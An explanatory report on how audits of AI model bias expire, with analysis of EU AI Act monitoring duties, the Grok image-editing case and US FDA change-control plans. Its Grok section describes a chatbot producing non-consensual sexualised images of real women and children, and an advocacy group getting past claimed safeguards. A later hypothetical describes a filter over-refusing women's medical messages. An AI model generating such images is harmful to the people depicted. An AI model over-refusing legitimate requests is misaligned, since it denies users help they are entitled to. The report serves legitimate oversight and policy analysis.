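The first audit covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and DeepSeek's was no longer available through the service that Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which included the version date. It still favoured elite graduates, but their average advantage had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A premium of 0.30 standard deviations for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared.

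The prompts were identical character for character, so they can't explain the difference. A joint test of nine effects found that the overall pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005), but the evidence for any single effect is weaker. The fall in the elite premium was significant when the analysis treated every request as independent, but not when it accounted for the study having only 36 founder names. But a repeat five weeks later gave a premium of 0.38, so the result did not vary much between runs.

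Whether the 2025 audit had "expired" therefore depends on what someone used it for. GPT-4.1 still favoured elite graduates, and a further test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more in the premium. An organisation relying on the exact size of the premium, or on the result for French names, would probably have been wrong.

### The same bias in successor models

All four replacements also favoured elite graduates. The table uses the September 2026 result for GPT-4.1 because its successor was tested on the same day. The results for the other old models are from September 2025.

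| Provider | Premium, old model | Premium, successor | Gap in euros, old model | Gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. With the new model, Mistral's premium shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the standard deviation of the investments fell from €106,000 to €39,000. An audit should report the gap in both euros and standard deviations.

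DeepSeek's bias shifted from how much money founders received toward whether they received any. Elite graduates' advantage in the chance of being funded rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid out would have reported an improvement.

The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. The bias favoured elite graduates in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October, Facchini tried six models on six different pitches and found a significant premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

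### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the public documents of the five model developers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The notice these companies promise before withdrawing a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given in the study's cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
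| Anthropic | 60 days | None due yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company didn't say whether either reason applied. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, which is twice as long as even a six-month notice period.

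A redirect is easier to overlook than a retirement, after which requests eventually stop working. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but the responses didn't show it. In Facchini's audits, the elite premium was 0.41 for the older model and 0.61 for the newer one.

A provider may change how it runs the same model without publishing the date. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Such a change could explain the results for GPT-4.1, but no document shows that one took place between the two audits.

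### Would version records and triggered audits help?

Facchini proposes that every response should identify the model that produced it. Organisations would store this record and repeat their audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint, a code that identifies the setup behind a response. The study's own cases provide a test of these proposals:

| Case | Would a model name in each response reveal it? | Would an announcement trigger a new audit in time? |
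|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash redirected to 3.8 | Yes | Yes, if somebody reads the changelog |
| Retirement of the 2025 models | Yes | Yes |
| Different results from GPT-4.1 | No, if only the way OpenAI ran it changed | No, the retirement notice came a month after the second audit |
| Different results from Claude Fable 5.1 | No, the name stayed the same | No, there was no announcement |

Claude's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, while the model's name stayed the same. Facchini reran each model only once, so this could be an unusually large variation between runs. If the change was real, it couldn't have been detected from the model's name, but it might have been from a fingerprint that changed whenever the provider altered its servers, filters or default settings.

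Chauvin and colleagues' method could fill part of this gap. OpenAI returned log probabilities for GPT-4.1, so an hourly check costing cents a year could have shown a customer when to repeat the audit. At roughly one likely change per endpoint per year, the extra audits would be affordable. They couldn't be much smaller than the original, though, because 5,400 requests are barely enough to detect a change of 0.10 in the premium. For models that don't return log probabilities, customers would need to repeat the audit on a schedule as well as after announcements.

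Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one. This would produce longer-lasting evidence about the direction of a bias, but DeepSeek's results show why it can't replace a test of the model in use. The advice to keep the exact prompts is easier to follow and worthwhile, since those files ruled out one explanation for GPT-4.1's changed results. In 2025, however, Facchini's software didn't store the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the first set of answers is the code that sent the requests.

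The study has other limits. Facchini developed the theory about expiring audits after collecting the data from the first two rounds, so those results can't count as an independent test of it. The comparisons with successor models, except for OpenAI's, mix the effect of the new model with the effects of other changes over a year. Nobody checked whether people associate the 36 names with the intended origins, and a single person classified the providers' documents, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have private contracts with stronger guarantees. Because the study tested text models on one kind of decision, its figures can't show how quickly an audit of an image generator goes out of date.

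## What European Union law requires after release

Outside auditors depend on the access a company allows. Public authorities in the European Union can demand more, mainly under the AI Act of 2024. The Act doesn't require every company to monitor its systems; a company's duties depend on what its system is for and how capable the underlying model is. Most image generators fall outside the main monitoring duty.

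The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. Article 3 defines both terms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the July 2026 changes marked.

### Three products under the AI Act

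| Product | Classification | Main duties after release | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app that generates pictures | Usually not high-risk | No monitoring duty under Article 72 | None |
| Tool that ranks job applications, built on a text model | High-risk | Monitor the system, manage its risks, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Separate rules for models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

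Article 3 defines post-market monitoring for AI systems in general, but Article 72 makes it compulsory only for high-risk ones. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing, but not generating "a photo of a doctor". The app's provider must mark its pictures as AI-generated and obey the Act's prohibitions, but the app could draw every doctor as a man for years without the provider breaching Article 72.

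Suppose a small company builds the recruitment tool on another developer's text model and sells it to employers. The company is the tool's provider, and the employers are its deployers. The provider is therefore responsible for the tool even though its most important part, the model, belongs to another developer. A redirect like the one Google made for Gemini 3.7 Flash could change the tool without its provider doing anything.

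The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, and the provider's advertisements count as evidence of that purpose. A general chatbot can become high-risk once a company markets it for choosing between applicants, even if nobody retrains the model.

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task and serve as the basis for many products. It counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An image generator built into a large language model can be part of such a model, but a small standalone image model probably isn't one.

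### Monitoring a high-risk system under Article 72

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, moving the start date for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

From then on, providers will need a monitoring system based on a written plan. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the product's lifetime, so only waiting for complaints would not be enough. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The plan must be part of the technical documentation, which the provider has to prepare before release.

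The data must let the provider evaluate "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security, among other things. None sets a permitted gap between men and women on a shortlist. They address bias mainly by requiring providers to manage risks to fundamental rights and to examine datasets for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination.

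Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, could check whether the tool favours applications written with a chatbot, especially if some groups of applicants use chatbots more than others.

Providers will often lack the most useful data. A company that sells a hiring tool sees the scores, but the employer has the records of who was interviewed and hired. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider, but it doesn't clearly entitle the provider to hiring records. A provider would be wise to secure access to them by contract.

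The original Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The amended article instead requires guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of recruitment tools three months to use it and, unlike the template originally required, the guidance doesn't bind them.

### Risk management and biased feedback loops

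Article 9 requires providers to manage risk continuously and to use their monitoring data to identify new risks. They must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the agreed limits that researchers seldom set.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

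A hypothetical example shows how such a loop grows. Equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply for jobs, and a company's hiring tool shortlists 1.2 men for every woman. The company then trains the tool on these shortlists, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of men to women by 1.2.

| Round | Men for every woman | Men's share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 55% |
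| 2 | 1.44 | 59% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 63% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 71% |

Men's share rises by only about four percentage points each time. A provider that compared each version with the previous one might accept every increase, so it should also compare every version with the first baseline.

Article 15 is unclear about systems that don't learn by themselves. A provider could argue that its tool is fixed because engineers retrain it by hand every few months. The same bias can develop whether a system is retrained by hand or learns by itself, and the provider would still have to address it as a risk under Article 9.

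### When discrimination is a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
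- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Discrimination can count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. EU employment law prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. On that reading, the definition would apply roughly as follows:

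| Event | Would the provider have to report it? |
|---|---|
| The tool marks women down, and an employer rejects them as a result | Very likely |
| The tool marks women down in an internal test, and no employer uses the scores | Probably not, because no breach has followed |
| The tool favours graduates of elite universities, as in Facchini's audits | Only if this disadvantages a protected group without justification |
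| An image app draws every doctor as a man | No, because the app isn't high-risk |

The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has already established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. A discriminatory recruitment tool sold across Europe could meet that definition.

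Statistical evidence makes it hard to say when a provider became aware of an incident. Suppose a team checks shortlists every week and waits for a second significant result to confirm the first. If the 15-day reporting period began with the first result, the team has already used seven days. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so a team that strongly suspects discrimination shouldn't wait to report until it has measured the exact size of the effect.

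The provider has to investigate without delay. However, until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. A provider planning a rollback should therefore preserve the faulty version, its settings and its logs.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also track serious incidents, report them without undue delay and keep their models secure.

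The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the law. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release and to giving independent evaluators access to them. For monitoring, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy.

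The Code's deadlines for a first incident report mostly match those in Article 73:

| Incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | Systemic-risk model, Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

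Little in these rules concerns ordinary bias. The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so large-scale discrimination could qualify.

But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older and weaker image generators also produce demographic stereotypes. A company could reasonably argue that its model's tendency to depict doctors as men falls outside Article 55. That argument would be harder to make for a model whose discrimination had affected thousands of employers' decisions, because the duty to report incidents also covers breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

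The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces these duties. It can request documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, if necessary with access to the programming interface or source code. It can also require a provider to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

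### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA) can apply to image generators that Article 72 does not cover. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination.

Whether an image generator is covered depends on the service around it. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the extra duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, so they may not apply to its image generator. A Commission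 source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is".

### The Grok image-editing case

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users could have Grok edit images posted on X. People used it to undress real women and children in pictures.

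The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. It could estimate this from a sample because Grok posted the images publicly on X.

The companies changed the product several times in January. The dates below come from the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026*, and the descriptions of the safeguards come from the companies themselves.

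| Date | Change or finding |
|---|---|
| 4 January | xAI strengthens its safeguards against sexualised images of children |
| 9 January | Only paying users can generate images |
| 14 January | X announces measures to stop Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Guardian reports that it could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X |
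| 20 January | The restrictions on images of real people apply worldwide, on X and on Grok's website |

The Commission opened a formal DSA investigation on 26 January, after all of these changes, so public anger must have prompted them rather than the formal case. Regulators may have pressed the companies privately before then, though.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into two possible failures by X. The company may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. It may also have failed to send the Commission a special risk assessment before releasing functions with a critical impact on its risks. This second duty applies to an update rather than a whole product, and the company must meet it before users get the update.

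Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If a platform could leave out an integrated image generator, its risk report would describe little of the service people use.

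### Why the Amsterdam court didn't accept the fixes

A Dutch court acted before the Commission did. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and two X companies in February. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the group had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly.

In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still produce intimate images of real people without consent. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok didn't check whether he had agreed.

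The companies answered that they had tried the same prompts on X and that Grok had refused. The court found this insufficient, and statistics support that finding. If a prompt succeeds one time in ten, a single retry will be refused 90% of the time. Even 30 refusals in a row would show only that the success rate is below 10%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

The court found other gaps in the evidence. The companies claimed that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material but also argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance. They hadn't tested prompts that specified a child's age, because making such material is illegal. The measures of 4 and 20 January apparently didn't cover Grok's standalone app.

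On 26 March, the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing undressing images of people living in the Netherlands unless they have expressly consented. It also prohibited xAI from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The X companies may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaches the prohibitions that apply to them. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and must explain in writing how it has complied. The companies argued that users make the images, with Grok as only a tool. The court replied that xAI controls Grok's functions and is therefore the right party to prevent the abuse, whether or not it is liable for the images.

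The remaining evidence on whether the corrections worked is mixed. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) summarises an investigation by Wired, which found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Their presence shows a failure to remove images, but not when users made them. Since the Dutch order on real people covers residents of the Netherlands, these examples don't show that xAI breached it.

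The Commission's investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the DSA. Ten months is not unusually long for such a case. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the Commission investigated X for two years before fining it €120 million in late 2025, partly over its blue checkmarks. The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Neither the fine nor the remedies concerned Grok.

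Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Unlike the monitoring duties in Article 72, the ban applies to image generators even if they aren't high-risk.

The Grok case shows that authorities can force changes to an image generator, but it's a weak precedent for demographic bias. The Amsterdam court relied on data-protection law for images of real people and on a general duty of care for images of fictional children. One unlawful picture was enough to support the claim. A picture of a male doctor generated from a neutral prompt is lawful and doesn't show a real person, even if the system produces such pictures repeatedly.

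### How to assess a monitoring file

Because the official template for Article 72 isn't out, the following is an interpretation of Articles 9, 72 and 73, with lessons from the DSA and the Amsterdam judgment. An assessor could examine five parts of a provider's file:

| Part | Good evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | It names the risks, the groups affected and the person responsible, and covers every way of using the system | It covers the website but not the app |
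| Sampling | It explains how the provider chose the outputs, how many it checked and who labelled them | The only data are complaints |
| Thresholds | The provider set them before seeing the results | A limit rises just after the system exceeds it |
| Decisions | Each finding has a date, the evidence, and the reasons for acting or not | The same finding recurs and nobody responds |
| Corrections | The old and new versions took the same tests, and results from real use agree | The provider retried one failed prompt |

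The assessor should read the sampling method and the thresholds together, because a provider can rarely keep a promise to act on small differences if it samples too few cases to detect them. Suppose a provider promises to investigate if the tool shortlists women at a rate three percentage points lower than men. Each month it checks 200 applications from women and 200 from men, and the tool normally shortlists about 20% of each. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to eight points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 20% to 17%, the provider would need about 2,600 applications from each sex, or 13 months of samples.

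Paired test applications that differ only in the name would help the assessor check for bias. The assessor would still need results from real applications, because invented CVs may lack the career breaks or foreign diplomas that trigger it. Checking real applications for ethnic bias may also require sensitive data, which the provider could use only under the conditions in Article 4a.

The decisions may be the most revealing part of the file. In a separate DSA case about scam advertisements, the European Commission criticised Meta for failing to learn from experience (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the risk remained largely unchanged. Meta can contest these preliminary findings, but they suggest that recording a problem year after year without responding effectively will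 count against a company. A recruitment provider whose reports keep describing the same gap between men and women should expect similar criticism.

When a provider offers proof of a correction, the Amsterdam judgment suggests asking whether it repeated the prompt often enough for the refusals to be reliable evidence, whether it also tested slightly different requests, and whether the correction works everywhere people can use the system. An assessor could ask for the logs and rerun a few of the tests.

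A provider's file can be complete even if its system is unfair, because the Act gives no numerical limit for bias. A provider could set a lenient threshold and meet it every month. The assessor would then have to judge whether the threshold complies with discrimination law, which can't be determined from the monitoring data.

### Arguments about the delay

Industry had asked for a longer postponement than it got. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were harming Europe's ability to compete. The Commission delayed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards and other tools for meeting them weren't ready.

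This argument is reasonable for duties that rely on those standards, such as demonstrating an adequate level of accuracy, but less convincing for monitoring. A provider doesn't need a European standard to sample its tool's recommendations, record who was shortlisted and write down what it did about a gap.

In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data-protection authorities worried that the delay could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. They asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions such as the nudification ban help when authorities haven't vigorously enforced existing ones.

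National authorities may not be ready either. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The ban's date had been public for months, so more time doesn't guarantee that governments will prepare, though supporters of the delay could cite the missing frameworks as a reason to wait.

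Employers must obey equality and data-protection law throughout the delay. An applicant who suspects a tool is biased can already bring a claim, but will seldom have the records needed to compare their treatment with other people's. Those records may not exist by the time the duties begin. Recruitment companies will probably have replaced most of their current models by then, given how quickly the models in Facchini's audits disappeared.

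## When an update needs a new legal assessment

Some AI systems have to pass a legal assessment before release, and every later correction raises the question of whether that assessment still holds. Suppose hospitals use a text model to read patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggest to a nurse how urgent each case is. The tool recognises 92% of emergencies among men but only 84% among women, and its maker has a correction that would raise the figure for women to 90%. If the hospitals see 1,000 emergencies among women a month, then during a six-month wait for approval the tool would miss 360 emergencies that the corrected version would have caught.

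Letting every update through without a new assessment can allow small declines to add up. If each monthly update lowered the tool's accuracy by one percentage point, nobody might object to any single update, but after a year the hospitals would be using a tool 12 percentage points less accurate than the one that passed.

### Substantial modification in EU law

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before release to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under the definition reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

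A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. However, Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that, under the EU's general guide to product law, the provider does not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

It isn't clear whether a correction that only makes a system fairer "affects" its compliance. The product guide's test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, which would exclude pure improvements. The Act's wording is broader and could include them. A provider also can't know that a change is a pure improvement until it has tested for side effects. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

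The test doesn't apply to most image generators. They never needed a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to repeat.

According to the law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin can also stay exempt from them as long as its design doesn't change. A provider might then leave a known bias uncorrected, because correcting it could make the system subject to all of those duties.

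### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) covers systems that keep learning after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it at the start and recorded it in the technical documentation. Engineers who retrain a system by hand can probably rely on the definition of "substantial modification", which excludes planned changes.

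The provider can choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broad plan for future changes takes more work at the start but avoids reassessments later. Schnurr notes that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but the Act doesn't specify how precise a plan must be. A plan that says only "We will retrain the model to improve it" would give an assessor nothing to check.

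### When a customer makes the change

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens when a customer gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. In an example from CMS, a recruiter who uses Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs, then judges the candidates personally, is still a deployer. But if the recruiter's company uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system.

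Schnurr describes a case between these two, in which staff use a general assistant to compare candidates' skills and experience but do the ranking themselves. The law is unclear on such cases, and under a strict reading many ordinary employers could count as providers.

The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. But the Act doesn't appear to require customers to tell the original provider about their changes. The original provider could keep monitoring its own version without knowing that a customer's version behaves differently.

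### General-purpose models and the one-third threshold

Different rules apply to the general-purpose model underneath a product. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model's life begins with its main training run, and any further training by the same company, before or after release, counts as a new version of the same model. The company has to keep its documentation up to date but doesn't become the provider of a second model.

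Another company that trains the model further becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the further training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

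Corrections for bias will rarely come close to the threshold. Further training with 10²⁰ operations would be a ten-thousandth of the threshold in this example, yet it could change who appears in most of a model's pictures of doctors. The threshold measures the size of the training run, which doesn't reliably indicate how much the outputs have changed. Products built on the model also need separate consideration, because a small amount of training could leave the model legally the same but still count as a substantial modification of the hospital tool.

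### The US plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more detailed rules for planned changes. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The recommendations in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) aren't binding, but they show what the agency expects. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

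- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, of each change alone and of all of them together.

The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy by retraining on the same kind of data, accepting input from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

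For each change, the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The manufacturer compares the new version with the previous version and the original, which would expose a slow decline like the one in the hospital example. If the new version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA also asks how users will learn of the update, how the manufacturer will detect worse results in subgroups of patients, and whether it has criteria for a rollback.

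A plan can't change the device's intended use. The FDA gives several invented examples of where the limits lie:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps detection within a set margin | Claiming that the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more smartphones that meet the camera specification | A version for patients |
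| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The manufacturer of the patient monitor found the device's new ability by accident, but still needs a new application to advertise it. In the ventilator example, the change was on the list, but the manufacturer didn't follow the agreed test.

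Most manufacturers of AI devices don't yet use these plans, according to a research letter in JAMA Health Forum reported in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). Experience of how well the plans work is therefore limited, even for conventional AI.

### Devices that use generative AI

The FDA has no settled policy on how to assess generative devices or their updates. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, open for comment until 19 October. The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away.

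In the paper, the FDA is considering having manufacturers test the finished device as people will use it, because testing the underlying model alone isn't enough. After a change, manufacturers could repeat the original tests, and a change control plan is one way to arrange this. The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates by an outside model supplier, for instance through contracts or technical controls. Suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency for manufacturers to cite.

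It's unclear whether the FDA has authorised any generative device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says it doesn't appear to have done so, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the agency cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversation built around a fixed medical protocol, so the two sources may define a generative device differently.

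### Four updates to the hospital tool

In this example, the hospital tool is high-risk in the EU and a medical device in the United States. Its original assessments cover one planned change, retraining on more patient records of the same kind. To pass, the retrained tool must detect a larger share of emergencies among women, and the share it detects among men must fall by no more than two percentage points.

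| Update | EU AI Act | FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| New instruction to ask about symptoms more common in women | Disputed | New application very likely |
| Stricter filter for sexual content | Disputed | Depends on the effect on patients |
| Further training to reduce the gender skew | No new assessment if it stays within the plan | No new application if it follows the plan |
| Replacement model from an outside supplier | New assessment likely, unless the plan covers it | New application likely |

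The new one-line instruction could change the urgency rating of every patient. Schnurr lists revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may alter a system's risks. An instruction that affects only the tool's tone would clearly be routine, but one that moves women up the queue alters the tool's accuracy, which the Act regulates. The provider could still argue that a small improvement is maintenance. In the United States, an unplanned change needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and it would be hard to deny that an instruction meant to change which patients a nurse sees first could do so. If a hospital in the EU added the instruction itself and the change was substantial, the hospital would become the provider.

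A stricter filter could make the service worse for women. For example, it might withhold the rating for 4% of women's messages but only 1% of men's, because women more often mention pregnancy or vaginal bleeding. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper counts excessive refusal as a failure. Neither regime specifies how many wrongly blocked messages make a new assessment necessary.

The further training is the clearest case, provided the results meet the pass marks. If detection rises to 90% for women and falls to 91% for men, the provider can release the update in both the United States and the EU. If it falls to 88% for men, the provider can't use the plan in the United States, even though the gap between men and women has shrunk from eight points to two. In the EU, the change would exceed the planned limits and could count as substantial. Without a plan, the provider would probably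 need a new application in the United States. In the EU, the need for a new assessment would depend on the unresolved question about improvements.

A replacement model could change almost anything the tool does. Schnurr concludes that when a supplier replaces the model in a hiring tool with a newer one, the need for a new assessment depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. A provider could try to write a plan that allows any model that passes a fixed set of tests. It isn't known whether European authorities would accept such a plan, but the FDA's preference for specific changes suggests they wouldn't.

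If the supplier makes the switch without asking, patients will use the changed tool before its provider has tested it. A contract that fixes the model version and guarantees notice of changes would help, as would rerunning the tests every night.

### Is advance approval safe when side effects are hard to predict?

Advance approval lets a manufacturer correct a known fault quickly. It also makes the manufacturer set its pass marks before it sees results that could give it a reason to relax them. Innolitics argues more broadly for relying less on studies before release, because they test a single version months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The company sells help with FDA applications and would benefit from a lighter process, but its point about single versions is sound.

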